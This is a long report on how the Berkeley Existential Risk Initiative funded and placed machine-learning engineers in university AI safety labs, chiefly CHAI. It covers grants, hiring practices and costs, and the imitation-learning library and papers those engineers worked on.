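# How the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative placed machine-learning engineers in university AI safety labs

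## Why university labs wanted engineers employed by an outside charity

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is a small US public charity that gives free services to university researchers who study existential risks, meaning dangers that could end human civilization or permanently cripple it. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, founded BERI in 2017. Sawyer Bernath ran it from 2020, according to *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, a wiki entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum, or from 2019 to 2024, according to *Sawyer Bernath*, his biography at the research institute FAR.AI. BERI hires people, buys supplies and pays bills for the university groups it has agreed to serve, which it calls collaborators. In January 2024 it was working with 37 collaborators, and its core staff, who run the charity itself, had grown over the previous year from one full-time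 person to two. BERI also employed people who worked elsewhere, including, from about 2018 to 2023, machine-learning engineers whose daily work was set by a university lab. This report calls these engineers "placed engineers".

The main host for those engineers was the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at UC Berkeley under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. It started in August 2016, according to Rice's *Timeline of Center for Human-Compatible AI*. In *Progress Report*, Russell (2023) described its objective as turning AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", meaning AI that can be shown to benefit people. CHAI is part of the larger Berkeley AI Research Lab, and independent donors fund it.

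BERI first helped CHAI with event planning and web development, not machine learning. In 2017 CHAI arranged its first conference on short notice and outside business hours, when university staff were not available to help set up, so BERI hired an event coordinator. It also lent CHAI a web developer while CHAI was trying to hire its own contractor through the university. Smitha Milli, an incoming PhD student who had been looking after the website, wrote that the developer usually finished requests the same day and left her more time for research. In both cases CHAI knew what help it needed but could not get it quickly through the university. Providing an engineer was the same kind of help on a much larger scale.

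### Why money was not enough

The usual source of research money in American science discourages professors from spending it on an engineer's salary. Thompson and Chapin (2022) explained why in *Expanding Pathways for Career Research Scientists in Academia*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists. A staff scientist or engineer costs about as much as two or three graduate students. The National Science Foundation (NSF) gives proposals credit for their "broader impacts", and paying for students is one way to earn that credit. A professor in a tight competition who asks for an engineer therefore submits a weaker proposal than a rival who asks for students. Thompson and Chapin call this the "research scientist tax". Georgia Tech has also complained that software engineers' time costs too much for a typical research project and that grants tend to treat software as a byproduct.

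This explains much about universities in general but little about CHAI, because private donors do not score a lab on broader impacts, and a lab funded by gifts can avoid the tax. But anyone CHAI hired still had to be employed by the university.

University hiring procedures suit long-term jobs, but a lab's needs are often short-term. In *Should there be a BERI for animal welfare or global poverty?*, Bernath, posting under the forum name sawyer (2022), gave examples of what BERI did for researchers because their universities made it hard: hiring a research assistant for a month on two days' notice, paying a contractor in another country, keeping up a monthly software subscription, buying from a supplier the university doesn't support, and hiring a software engineer. Most of these are cheap, but they are difficult because many people have to approve them and approval takes time.

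A university can restrict hiring for reasons unrelated to a particular lab's finances, so even a well-funded lab may be unable to hire. In March 2025, after the main period of the placements, the University of California announced a systemwide hiring freeze in response to threatened cuts to federal research funding (Los Angeles Times, 2025).

Even after the university approves a post, the lab still has to attract someone to fill it. Thompson and Chapin point out that research software engineers are among the most sought-after people in private AI teams, while career posts for them at universities are uncommon and carry less pay and status than the tenure track. *2024 NSF CSSI-Cybertraining-SCIPE PI Meeting August 12 to 13, 2024, Charlotte, NC* (2025), a report on a meeting of researchers with NSF software and computing grants, describes software engineering teams as highly valued in academia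 and the hardest to retain.

In labs without an engineer, graduate students write the code. They can be very good at it, but they leave, and Thompson and Chapin describe promising projects that wither when the student who wrote the software graduates. Their memo is advocacy, and its evidence on this point is mostly their own experience and that of their field. The explanation is still plausible, because a student has every reason to write code that is just good enough for the next paper.

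### BERI's argument in 2017

Incentives were the core of the case that BERI made to Open Philanthropy, the foundation (since renamed Coefficient Giving) that funded its work with CHAI. Young academics advance by publishing, so spending time cleaning up a lab's code for public release does little for their careers. The same task can appeal more to a contractor who hopes to work in industry, where employers value a concrete product.

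A machine-learning engineer was first on the list of people BERI wanted to hire for CHAI. The engineer would help release CHAI's software as open source, reproduce published AI results in a form CHAI could use, implement theoretical algorithms, and compare the performance of different algorithms. The list continued with a Python developer to resolve conflicts between software packages, an illustrator, and a typesetter for papers.

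The argument for having an outside charity employ the engineers, rather than the university, rested on BERI's size. As a small charity, BERI could decide quickly whether to spend money or take on work, and it had few restrictions on what it could fund. It could also "try before we buy", in its words, by giving several contractors short paid projects, typically two months long, before offering one of them a longer engagement. BERI expected to try a few people for each role, and considered this freedom one of its main strengths compared with a research group inside a university.

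BERI also hoped that cheap, willing help would improve morale by making researchers feel supported in a way that academics usually don't. This effect is hard to test, though it fits what Milli wrote about the website.

BERI had incorporated only in February 2017 and admitted that it had no robust track record. Its testimonials were about the conference and the website. Gianna Kone, an administrator for Russell at Berkeley, praised BERI for filling gaps outside the department's working hours. Her praise is good evidence that the gaps existed, but it doesn't show whether a charity could recruit and keep a good engineer.

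Funders accepted this reasoning on fairly little evidence. *March 2017* (2017) records an early grant by the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on existential risk. The grantmaker knew Critch, thought the basic idea made sense, and expected an organization outside any single university to move faster and serve several universities. Open Philanthropy's "impression" was that academic institutions often struggle to spend money flexibly on technical and administrative support, and it valued BERI to the extent that it could give CHAI that support.

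A later grant was specifically for engineers. *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2019), an entry from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, dates the award to January 2019. Open Philanthropy made the grant because conversations with professors and students led it to conclude that CHAI could make more progress with more engineering help. Together, the two explanations cover both parts of the case, that CHAI lacked engineers and that universities buy things inefficiently. Neither includes a comparison with how long Berkeley would have taken to hire the same person, or at what salary, which would have been better evidence than anything in the proposal.

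### What collaborators reported

The best public evidence that BERI's help made a difference is a January 2022 survey. BERI sent it to 58 people, including at least one from each of its 14 university collaborations, and received 28 anonymous replies. BERI deliberately favored people it had helped recently, and 47 of the 58 had received help in 2021.

Respondents estimated that 35% of their projects with BERI's help would not have happened without it, and that another 54% would have happened anyway but gone more slowly or taken more of their own time. For about a tenth of the projects, the help presumably changed little. Respondents estimated that BERI made 1% of projects slower or more difficult. That figure comes from one person who said 20%; the other 22 people who answered the question said zero.

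The percentages are averages over collaborators, so one with a single project counts as much as one with thirty. BERI warned that the simplified figures assume every collaborator had the same number of projects, which was not the case. The 35% in the first result is therefore not a share of everything BERI did.

There are bigger reasons for caution. BERI ran the survey itself, about services it gave away, and 30 of the people it asked did not reply. Respondents had to guess what would have happened without BERI, and people who like an organization that helps them probably guess generously. Most important here, the questions covered every service BERI offered, so a rescued workshop and a year of engineering both count as projects, and the results do not separate the placed engineers from the rest.

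The comments explain how BERI helped, which the numbers do not. One respondent praised simple help with processes "that are otherwise incredibly painful or impossible", and others mentioned speed and how little administrative time BERI asked of them. These benefits matched the predictions in the 2017 argument. One of the few complaints came from a person who lost BERI's support by leaving an organization and had to move operations elsewhere. BERI's help was tied to the group, and a researcher might discover this only after leaving.

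I would not put much weight on the exact figure of 35%, but the survey is good evidence that the administrative obstacles were real.

### Choosing groups and not projects

BERI gave donors a targeted way to support AI safety research at universities. University research groups keep the field in contact with mainstream computer science, but they have to work through university administration, and a gift to BERI helps them avoid some of it. Donors could also earmark money for one collaborator, although a small earmark may only free BERI's other funds for use elsewhere.

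The lab then decides how the donor's money is spent. In 2017 BERI told Open Philanthropy that its executive director vetted every task for impact, but in practice BERI came to exercise its judgment mainly in choosing which groups to support. The Fund for Alignment Research, a non-profit that started in 2022 and expected to support many of the same people, described BERI as hiring primarily at its partners' request and called itself "more opinionated" than BERI.

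A placed engineer is therefore worth about as much as the research the lab assigns. Someone who thinks CHAI's agenda is mistaken has no reason to pay for faster progress on it, however well BERI handles the hiring. BERI more or less acknowledged this in 2017, when it proposed to treat satisfied collaborators as a sign of success "to the extent that we trust our choice of collaborators". A funder can infer from a lab's satisfaction that it got what it wanted, but still has to judge whether the lab wanted the right thing.

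### Other ways to get an engineer

Universities can hire engineers themselves if they have enough money and patience. Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, put $40 million over five years into software engineering centers at four universities, according to Georgia Tech, one of the four. That averages $2 million a year for each center. According to the eScience Institute's *New Software Engineering Center to Accelerate Scientific Discovery at UW*, the University of Washington's center is meant to get promising prototype code past the technical barriers to wider use. Schmidt Sciences reports that an institute at Cambridge in the same network employs a dozen software engineers to work with climate researchers.

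In AI research, Harvard's Kempner Institute has its own senior director of AI and machine-learning engineering and a team that includes a research software engineer and a GPU computing specialist, according to its *Org Chart 2.3.25* (2025). Princeton has gone further by giving research software engineers a promotion ladder, which *Designing and Implementing a Comprehensive Research Software Engineer Career Ladder* (2026) presents as a case study.

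These arrangements offer an engineer fellow engineers to work with and some prospect of promotion. BERI was poorly placed to offer either, because its core staff could be as small as one person. Pay was less of a problem. Grantable's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, which compiles tax filings, lists two machine-learning engineers at BERI who were paid about $171,000 and $141,000 in 2023. Outside employment could therefore avoid slow hiring and perhaps low salaries, but it did not provide the missing career path.

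But a lab that needs one person for one project can't wait for a university to build an engineering center. When BERI advertised for an engineer to work with the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst, it had funding for at least a year, and an extension depended on raising more. A permanent university post would have been a poor fit for a job with such limited funding.

A funder could instead pay the engineer directly, which involves one fewer organization and may be the best choice for a short, independent project. But in a placement, somebody has to handle payroll and taxes, end the arrangement if it goes badly, and find a replacement if the engineer quits. With a direct grant, those jobs fall to the engineer, the professor or the funder, none of whom wants them. The Long-Term Future Fund paid for the UMass Amherst engineer through a project grant, with BERI as the employer.

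The Fund for Alignment Research was founded by four AI safety researchers, two of them PhD candidates at Berkeley. They had noticed that many academics wanted more collaborators but lacked "the institutional framework and hiring pipeline" to get them. This supports BERI's diagnosis, but also suggests a need that BERI's service didn't meet. The founders described BERI as providing "operations as a service" and their own organization as providing "a technical team as a service". BERI hired people at a lab's request, whereas the new organization would recruit, train and manage its own engineers and lend their work to researchers.

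That difference matters because engineers need direction. According to the report of the 2024 NSF meeting, engineers work best from clear requirements, but researchers are reluctant to spend time writing them and suffer in their careers if they do. A lab with a placed engineer still has to do this work, whereas an organization with its own technical managers can take over part of it.

The Fund for Alignment Research has since become FAR.AI and now leads its own research. In its job advertisement, *Research Engineer*, FAR.AI offers engineers $100,000 to $190,000 a year, code review, regular mentoring and authorship on papers. This addresses the career problem much better than a year's contract in somebody else's lab, but the professor no longer decides what the engineer does. The independent institute therefore doesn't suit a funder who wants to help a particular university group, though it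 looks like the stronger option for one who mainly wants good safety research from good engineers.

AI agents have probably weakened the case for placed engineers since then, though this is inferred from what agents can do, not from evidence about labs. Agents can now often finish long software tasks whose results are easy to check. Much of the job BERI described in 2017 consists of such tasks, like reproducing a known result or fixing conflicts between packages, and a graduate student can now hand a lot of it to an agent. Labs still need someone to decide what is worth building and to maintain it for years. They also still have administrative trouble. In 2026 BERI reported more than 115 active collaborations and growing demand for operational support. The lab position it was advertising at the time was at Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory, for a part-time research assistant with some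 technical background.

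## How the engineers were hired, supervised and paid for

A lab that wanted an engineer from BERI first had to become a collaborator. In 2017 the process was informal. Researchers told BERI what help they lacked, and its executive director considered how much good that help would do and whether someone else would provide it anyway. From 2020 BERI held open calls to which university groups and individual academics could apply. According to the EA Forum, these were in May 2020, April 2021, May 2022 and July 2023. In the 2023 call, BERI listed "hiring experts for research support" among the common uses of its help, along with buying equipment, software and food.

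BERI took on new groups as trial collaborators, which makes sense for a charity whose main decision is which groups to accept. *EA Organization Updates* (2020) lists the six from the 2020 call: the Autonomous Learning Laboratory at UMass Amherst, the InterACT Lab at UC Berkeley, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, Yale Effective Altruism and two pairs of researchers at Cornell. BERI already collaborated with CHAI, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. By the end of 2021, the UMass Amherst laboratory and the Stanford initiative had become full collaborators.

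The agreement covers the group, which causes trouble when people move, as one respondent to BERI's 2022 survey found. In principle, a placed engineer is easier to move than a university employee, because BERI can keep paying the same person after a professor changes campus. But BERI would have to accept the professor's new group, and the donor would have to agree.

### Finding the money

When a collaborator asked for a person, BERI could fund the post from general donations or from a grant for one lab or project. It used such grants for the engineers at CHAI and UMass Amherst. General donations were more flexible, but BERI had to keep raising them. In late 2020 it asked donors for $250,000 to hire contracted researchers and research assistants, and another $170,000 for specialists ranging from software engineers to productivity coaches.

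In its 2017 proposal, BERI asked for enough money to cover 18 months. It wanted the money before it recruited anyone because it found it hard to operate without being able to guarantee contractors at least a year of work, and it did not want to commit its own staff to projects that might run out of funds. At the time it had about $50,000, including a $5,000 loan that it had to repay that year.

Later funding for engineers often covered only a year. Open Philanthropy's November 2019 grant included one year of support for machine-learning researchers, and when BERI advertised the UMass Amherst job in November 2021, it could promise only "at least one year". A one-year grant lets a funder see results before paying more, but the engineer may have to start looking for another job after eight or nine months, soon after learning the lab's code. If they leave, the lab may lose the only person who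 can maintain what they built.

A small charity may also have to repay a grant it has already received, and if it has spent the money on salaries, it has to find the repayment elsewhere. EA Forum records a $100,000 donation to BERI from the Future Fund, a grantmaker financed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022. In February 2024 BERI announced that it had returned all its FTX funds.

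### Choosing and supervising the engineer

In 2018, BERI advertised for a machine-learning engineer for CHAI. A CHAI PhD student recommended the job to other people in AI safety because the engineer could have a large impact and learn enough about technical research to do it later. The chance to learn research would attract able engineers who wanted to become researchers, but it also gave them a reason to leave once they had learned enough.

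Under BERI's 2017 policy, candidates first did a paid trial, typically for two months. BERI budgeted for several trials per role to find people who were "capable, reliable, and communicative". A lab can learn more from two months of real work than from an interview, especially about whether an engineer can turn a researcher's vague request into something useful. But few engineers with a secure job will give it up for a two-month contract, so trials like this favor freelancers and people between jobs. The lab also has to explain its code to candidates who may not stay. It is unclear whether BERI kept the two-month trial when it later hired full-time engineers.

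BERI originally planned to use contractors for every CHAI role. Open Philanthropy's grant for engineers allowed BERI to hire them "temporarily or permanently", and by late 2020 BERI said it employed two engineers at CHAI. A contract is quicker to arrange and easier to end than employment. But US tax authorities may regard a full-time engineer who takes daily instructions as an employee, and an organization that calls such a person a contractor risks back taxes and penalties.

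Once an engineer started, the lab set the daily work and BERI handled the employment. BERI had little capacity for technical supervision. Critch, its first executive director, had full-time research work and wanted to spend at most one day a week managing the charity, and after Bernath arrived in 2019 BERI hired no more core staff for three years. A professor who was unhappy with an engineer's work therefore had to ask BERI to act, and BERI relied largely on the professor's account. An engineer who got too little guidance was in a worse position, because the professor who should have given it was usually the person best able to help.

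BERI did provide some protection against mistreatment. Its code of conduct applies to all employees and contractors, and on its *Transparency* page BERI invites them to report misconduct to the executive director or, anonymously, to a professional mediator who does not work for BERI. A placed engineer can therefore complain to someone outside the lab, but this does not help much with a stalled software project.

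A placement continued if the lab still wanted the engineer and someone would pay for more time. The lab's wish to continue is weak evidence that the engineer was worth the cost, because the lab did not pay the salary. A funder could learn more from the hours the engineer worked and what the lab did with the results. In 2017 BERI said it would track its contractors' hours, researchers' satisfaction and its own reasons for accepting or refusing requests. It planned to share these records with funders in confidence rather than publish them.

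### Whom BERI placed, and when

BERI started with a volunteer executive director, a part-time operations manager, a part-time IT consultant and a few contractors. Its 2017 list of jobs to fill at CHAI, roughly in order of priority, began with a machine-learning engineer, a generalist for special projects and an event coordinator. BERI expected these hires to help CHAI develop software for an AI virtual assistant and do related research.

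BERI also made grants in its first two years. It announced its first grants in September 2017, and the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn gave its grants program about $5 million that December, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. In January 2018 BERI granted $800,000 to the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that wanted to buy a permanent venue. This was about twice what Open Philanthropy had given BERI for its core staff and its work with CHAI.

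In August 2019 BERI handed over Tallinn's grantmaking to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started with about $2 million from BERI. BERI then concentrated on services for researchers, mostly at universities. It became easier to judge as an employer of engineers because it no longer gave large sums to unrelated organizations. Because of those earlier grants, readers can infer very little about placements from BERI's total income before 2020.

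BERI employed two engineers at CHAI in late 2020. In September of that year, Russell counted nine faculty investigators, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers and a staff of five at the center. Even if the engineers worked only for the graduate students and postdocs, each had about 15 people to support. Dividing their time equally would have given each person very little help, so somebody had to choose which projects got it.

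BERI also placed people who were not engineers. In 2020 it hired the political scientists Robert Trager and Joslyn Barnhart as visiting senior research fellows with GovAI, an AI governance research center then at Oxford, along with a small team to support them. In October 2022 Tony Barrett advertised for a research assistant to help develop AI standards, in a post that the EA Forum lists under BERI. Funding for the assistant probably came from an April 2022 Open Philanthropy grant to BERI, which preceded a larger one for risk management frameworks and the analysis of AI standards. BERI could employ a standards assistant under the same arrangement as a machine-learning engineer, with a researcher directing the work.

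By July 2022 BERI was working with 22 research groups. sawyer (2022) wrote in *BERI is hiring a Deputy Director* that everyone BERI had hired in the previous three years worked inside a particular research group and had no responsibility for running BERI. He did not give the number of these hires, and Open Philanthropy's descriptions of its CHAI grants do not give the number of engineers.

The last machine-learning engineers on record are the two in BERI's 2023 tax filing, and it is unclear whether either worked at CHAI. BERI's *Transparency* page links to annual reports for 2020 to 2023, the likely source for yearly details of staff and projects, and to audited accounts for 2017 and for 2020 to 2023. The 2019 accounts had only a review, which is a lighter check than an audit, and the page lists none for 2018, so the formal reporting is thinnest for the years when the CHAI placements began.

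### What Open Philanthropy paid for

Open Philanthropy made grants to BERI from 2017 onwards. Five were for work with CHAI. The table lists these five and two grants for other purposes.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2017 | $403,890 | BERI's core staff and contractors for CHAI |
| January 2019 | $250,000 | Machine-learning research engineers for CHAI |
| November 2019 | $705,000 | One year of machine-learning researchers and two years of support for CHAI |
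| Probably February 2022 | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster for CHAI and a part-time system administrator |
| After February 2022 | $500,000 | Stipends, software and computing for CHAI interns over two years |
| October 2023 | $70,000 | A larger 2024 group of university collaborators |
| February 2024 | $713,000 | Risk management frameworks and analysis of AI standards |

The five CHAI grants come to almost $3 million, but most of that money did not pay for engineers. The Open Philanthropy grant of July 2017 matched BERI's budget of $162,490 for core operations and $241,400 for CHAI contractors over 18 months. The contractors included event staff and an illustrator as well as an engineer. BERI reserved the right to move money between roles within the collaboration, so engineering could have received anywhere from a small part to nearly all of the $241,400.

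Only the January 2019 award, which Good Ventures also recorded, was entirely for engineers. Open Philanthropy's November 2019 grant of $705,000 paid for both machine-learning researchers and general support for CHAI, and the public description does not give the split. The description also uses the term "researchers" for the staff, though BERI still called its two people at CHAI research engineers a year later.

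The largest grant, from Open Philanthropy, was mainly for CHAI's own computing cluster, but also paid for a part-time administrator to help manage it. Keeping the machines running is technical work, but it is different from implementing a researcher's algorithm. The date of February 2022 comes from the later grant for interns, in which Open Philanthropy referred to its previous support.

Adding up the grants could also miss some engineering costs. By July 2022, according to the EA Forum, BERI had received over $7 million from Tallinn, over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and about $5 million from other funders, some of which may have paid for engineers. It is unclear who paid for the engineers at CHAI after the November 2019 grant's one year of support ended.

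The one grant for engineers, made in January 2019, was $250,000. In February 2024, Open Philanthropy gave almost three times as much, $713,000, for standards work. Its October 2023 grant of $70,000 was for adding collaborators, and would not have paid for one full-time engineer for a year.

Open Philanthropy also gave BERI smaller grants for individual groups: $59,400 for the InterACT Lab, $35,000 for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and $30,000 over three years for Dylan Hadfield-Menell's Algorithmic Alignment Group. The last grant comes to $10,000 a year, enough to buy some equipment or pay a contractor for a few weeks. Most of the groups BERI served probably never had a placed engineer, so the number of groups is a poor measure of the engineering program's size.

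### What $250,000 buys

The number of engineer-years a grant buys is the grant amount divided by an engineer's full yearly cost, which is salary plus overhead (payroll taxes, benefits and administration).

If an engineer earns $100,000, the bottom of the range FAR.AI later advertised, and overhead adds 20%, the engineer costs $120,000 a year and the $250,000 grant pays for about 2.1 engineer-years. If the salary is $156,000, the average for BERI's two engineers in 2023, and overhead is 30%, the engineer costs $202,800 a year and the grant pays for only about 1.2 engineer-years. The higher yearly cost probably overstates what BERI paid in 2019, since it is based on 2023 salaries.

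Failed trials reduce these totals. A two-month trial that does not lead to a longer engagement costs $20,000 at the lower assumed rate and $33,800 at the higher one. After one failed trial at the higher rate, the grant pays for just under 13 months of engineering.

A funder who also has to support the charity's core staff gets less engineering time for the same money. BERI's 2017 budget allotted 67 cents to core operations for every dollar it allotted to CHAI contractors. With that overhead on a $100,000 salary, $250,000 would buy about 1.5 engineer-years. BERI was new then and hoped to serve other groups with the same core staff, so 67% is too high an estimate for a charity that already has many collaborators.

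If BERI already had two engineers at CHAI in 2019, the January grant would have funded them for seven to twelve months. Open Philanthropy made its next grant ten months later, which is consistent with a team of about two but does not prove that BERI had two engineers that early.

Placed engineers were a modest part of BERI's budget. BERI spent about $2.8 million in 2020 and $2.3 million in 2021. At the yearly costs above, two engineers would account for 9% to 14% of the 2020 total. The rest went to other services and staff.

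### What BERI does now

BERI now does much more administrative work for outside projects. BERI (2024) reported that in 2023 it took on twice as many new collaborators as in any previous year. On its website in 2026, BERI describes its work as university collaborations and fiscal sponsorship. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that handles a project's money and paperwork and lends it the legal status it lacks. BERI says it has supported more than 150 collaborations and 550 people since 2017 and spent over $33 million on programs. The 550 people include researchers and grantees, so the figure is not a count of BERI's hires.

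In a 2026 hiring notice, BERI said that it had active collaborations in 15 countries and had "exceeded $8.26M in grants in 2025". It did not specify whether it had received that money or passed it on. BERI was hiring a deputy director, at $110,000 to $150,000 a year, who would eventually run the charity and do what BERI described as five or six jobs at a larger organization. It had also advertised for a deputy director in 2022 and 2024. A lab that relies on BERI to employ its staff depends on a very small team, and should ask who would run payroll if a member of that team left.

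BERI still places people in labs. Its assistant for Princeton's Safe Robotics Laboratory starts at 10 hours a week, paid at $35 to $50 an hour, for a first term of six months. Six months' wages come to $9,100 to $13,000, compared with $50,000 for a full-time engineer on $100,000 a year. BERI expects to extend the job if it can raise the money.

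## What the engineers built at the Center for Human-Compatible AI

BERI did not insist on credit for its help, and CHAI's engineers listed UC Berkeley as their affiliation on their papers. Tracing what the placements produced therefore means first identifying the engineers.

CHAI's *Our People* lists two former research engineers, Cody Wild and Steven Wang, both at CHAI from 2018 to 2021. BERI very probably employed them, since their job title and dates match the post it advertised in 2018, and it had two engineers at CHAI in late 2020. But CHAI does not name their employer, although it names BERI as the employer of Russell's assistant, J.P. Gonzales. The omission is slight evidence against the match. BERI's claim to a share in Wild's and Wang's work depends on whether it employed them.

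The link to BERI is even weaker for Neel Alex, a co-author of one of the papers. In 2020 Russell named Alex among the students who had become involved in CHAI's work through its courses, and there is no sign that BERI ever paid Alex a salary.

Wild had previously worked for the security company Sophos on deep learning models that detect malicious files. Wang had studied at Berkeley and interned at CHAI. Russell (2022), in *CHAI Progress Report*, counted Wild among "fellow CHAI members".

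### Learning from people

Most of the engineers' known work is on how AI systems can learn from people. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a reward function scores the results of an agent's actions, and the agent gradually learns to act in ways that score higher. A reward function is easy to write for a game, but for many real tasks nobody knows how to write one, and an agent that maximizes a bad reward function can do something its designers never wanted.

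An agent can instead learn from demonstrations, which is called imitation learning. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 introduction to the field, divides the methods into those that copy the demonstrated behavior and those that infer the objective behind it. The simplest copying method, behavioral cloning, takes recorded pairs of an observation x and the demonstrator's action a. It makes the demonstrator's actions as probable as possible by finding the policy π (the agent's rule for choosing actions) that maximizes the average of log π(a | x). Inverse reinforcement learning instead looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations, then trains an agent on it.

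Inverse reinforcement learning is one kind of reward learning, a term for any method of inferring what a person wants. In another kind, researchers show people two clips of behavior, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function to the answers. Reward learning is close to CHAI's central idea, that a machine should be uncertain about what people want and treat their behavior as evidence of it.

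These methods are unusually sensitive to how they are coded. The 2022 paper *imitation*, by Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues, cites earlier findings that small implementation details can significantly change an imitation algorithm's performance. A researcher who compares a carefully tuned new method with a sloppy version of an old one may therefore report an improvement that comes only from the code.

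The test environment can also make results misleading. If a simulated robot's run ends when it falls over, and the learned reward happens to be positive at every step, the robot collects more reward by staying upright. It may then score well having learned almost nothing from the demonstrations. Gleave and colleagues advise against environments whose runs vary in length because such environments have confounded earlier evaluations.

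### The imitation library

CHAI addressed the coding problem with imitation, an open-source Python library that implements seven algorithms behind a common interface. Three are inverse reinforcement learning methods: a classic one for small problems whose states fit in a table, a simple baseline that estimates how densely the demonstrations cover each situation, and Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL). Three more learn by imitation: behavioral cloning; DAgger, which collects corrections from the demonstrator in situations the learner gets into; and Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), which trains a second network to tell the learner's behavior from the demonstrator's and rewards the learner when that network gets it wrong. The seventh learns a reward function from human comparisons, the approach AI companies later used to tune chatbots.

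Wang, an engineer placed by BERI, was the primary developer of the library's original version, written in the machine-learning framework TensorFlow. Sam Toyer, a CHAI PhD student, wrote first versions of several algorithms, and Scott Emmons led the initial move to PyTorch, a newer framework. Adam Gleave, another PhD student, managed the project. Erik Jenner wrote the first code for learning from comparisons, and Yawen Duan and Yulong Lin also contributed code. CHAI (2021) lists all three as interns that year.

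The design makes comparisons fairer. GAIL and AIRL, for example, share most of their training code and differ only in the network that evaluates behavior, so a difference in their scores is more likely to come from the algorithms themselves. Researchers can also change the reinforcement learning algorithm without rewriting the rest, whereas many older implementations tied an imitation method to a single one.

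Gleave and colleagues tested four of the seven algorithms on five simulated bodies that have to learn to move, running each combination five times. The table rescales their average scores so that random behavior gets 0 and the expert demonstrator gets 100.

| Environment | Behavioral cloning | DAgger | GAIL | AIRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 84 | 97 | 90 | 9 |
| Half Cheetah | 99 | 119 | 88 | 99 |
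| Hopper | 86 | 19 | 101 | 102 |
| Swimmer | 95 | 97 | 99 | 93 |
| Walker | 94 | 100 | 99 | 28 |

Most of the scores are close to the expert's, but three are very poor. One of these is AIRL on Ant. The original AIRL paper reported good results there, but on a custom version of the environment. The other two, AIRL on Walker and DAgger on Hopper, had no original results to compare against, and Gleave and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may simply do badly there. They may be right, but a bug would produce similar scores, so this remains open even though the library was built to settle such questions.

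Automated tests ran 98% of the library's code, compared with an estimated 89% for Stable Baselines2 and 49% for OpenAI Baselines, two better-known packages. That is high for research software, though a test can run a line of code without checking that it works correctly. The library's maintainers had also approved 103 changes in six months, while none of the six alternatives in the comparison had more than seven.

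BERI can claim credit for only part of this. By 2022 Wang was at ETH Zurich, and three of the paper's ten authors, including Mohammad Taufeeque, who ran the benchmarks, gave FAR.AI as their only affiliation. The test coverage and the scores therefore describe the library after at least a year of work by other people. It is unclear how much of Wang's code survived the change of framework, though its structure may have survived even if most of the code was replaced.

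Stable Baselines3, the successor to Stable Baselines2, dropped its own imitation algorithms and referred users to the imitation library instead. This is the best evidence that outsiders relied on the library, although the decision was not wholly independent, since Gleave and Maximilian Ernestus helped write both imitation and Stable Baselines3. Gleave's CV, whose latest publications date from 2024, still lists Gleave as a maintainer of imitation and both Stable Baselines packages. It gives them a combined total of over 10,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on the code-hosting site GitHub, but imitation's share of that total is not clear from the figure. It is unclear whether anyone actively maintained the library in 2025 and 2026.

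### A negative result about learning from images

Demonstrations take a lot of work to collect, so researchers would like agents to learn more from each one. In image recognition, one successful approach is representation learning, which first trains a network on a task that needs no human labels, such as reconstructing a compressed picture. The network learns to pick out useful features, so it needs fewer labeled examples for the real task. *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer et al., 2022) tested whether this also helps agents that learn by imitation.

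Wild was one of three joint first authors, and Wang and Alex were co-authors. The acknowledgements mention a grant from Open Philanthropy. This could be the money for BERI's engineers, but Open Philanthropy had also funded CHAI directly, so the grant could be either one.

The team broke existing methods down into interchangeable parts and used them to assemble five versions. The first reconstructed the current image. The second learned to recognize two altered copies of the same image as related, and the third learned to recognize successive images as related. The fourth predicted the next image from the current image and action, and the fifth predicted the action from two successive images. The researchers then combined these with imitation in three ways: as preparation for behavioral cloning, as an extra objective during it, and as preparation for GAIL.

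They ran all of this on ten tasks from three collections: the DeepMind Control Suite, where simulated bodies move; Procgen, a set of video games with randomly generated levels; and MAGICAL, which tests whether an agent can still do a task after its surroundings change. They did at least five runs for each combination, which implies a total of roughly 950 training runs or more.

The most important choice was the baseline. Reinforcement learning researchers had already found that augmentation alone, which means shifting, rotating or otherwise altering the training images, could match much more elaborate methods. Chen and colleagues therefore compared representation learning with behavioral cloning that already used well-tuned augmentation. The table gives some of their results for the first combination, representation learning as preparation for behavioral cloning. Higher scores are better,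 and the scales differ between tasks.

| Task | Plain cloning | Cloning with augmentation | Range across the five added methods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reacher (Control Suite) | 452 | 874 | 774 to 907 |
| Finger-spin (Control Suite) | 940 | 730 | 718 to 751 |
| Fruitbot, test levels (Procgen) | 2.2 | 13.7 | −3 to 15.6 |
| MatchRegions (MAGICAL) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.41 to 0.42 |
| MoveToRegion (MAGICAL) | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.81 to 0.83 |

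On Reacher, augmentation nearly doubled the score, and the best representation-learning method gained only another 4%. On MoveToRegion, augmentation hurt performance. All five representation-learning methods beat the augmented baseline there, but they did little more than recover the score of plain cloning.

Some of the small gains were probably luck. The researchers did not correct their significance tests for the number of comparisons. The full results for this combination include 70 comparisons, so three or four would be expected to look significant even if none of the methods worked.

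Adding representation learning as an extra training objective brought small but consistent gains on the Control Suite, such as about 4% to 5% on a running task. But on one MAGICAL task, a method that related successive images cut the score from 0.80 to 0.02. Chen and colleagues point out that they might have wrongly concluded that representation learning usually helps if they had used only the Control Suite.

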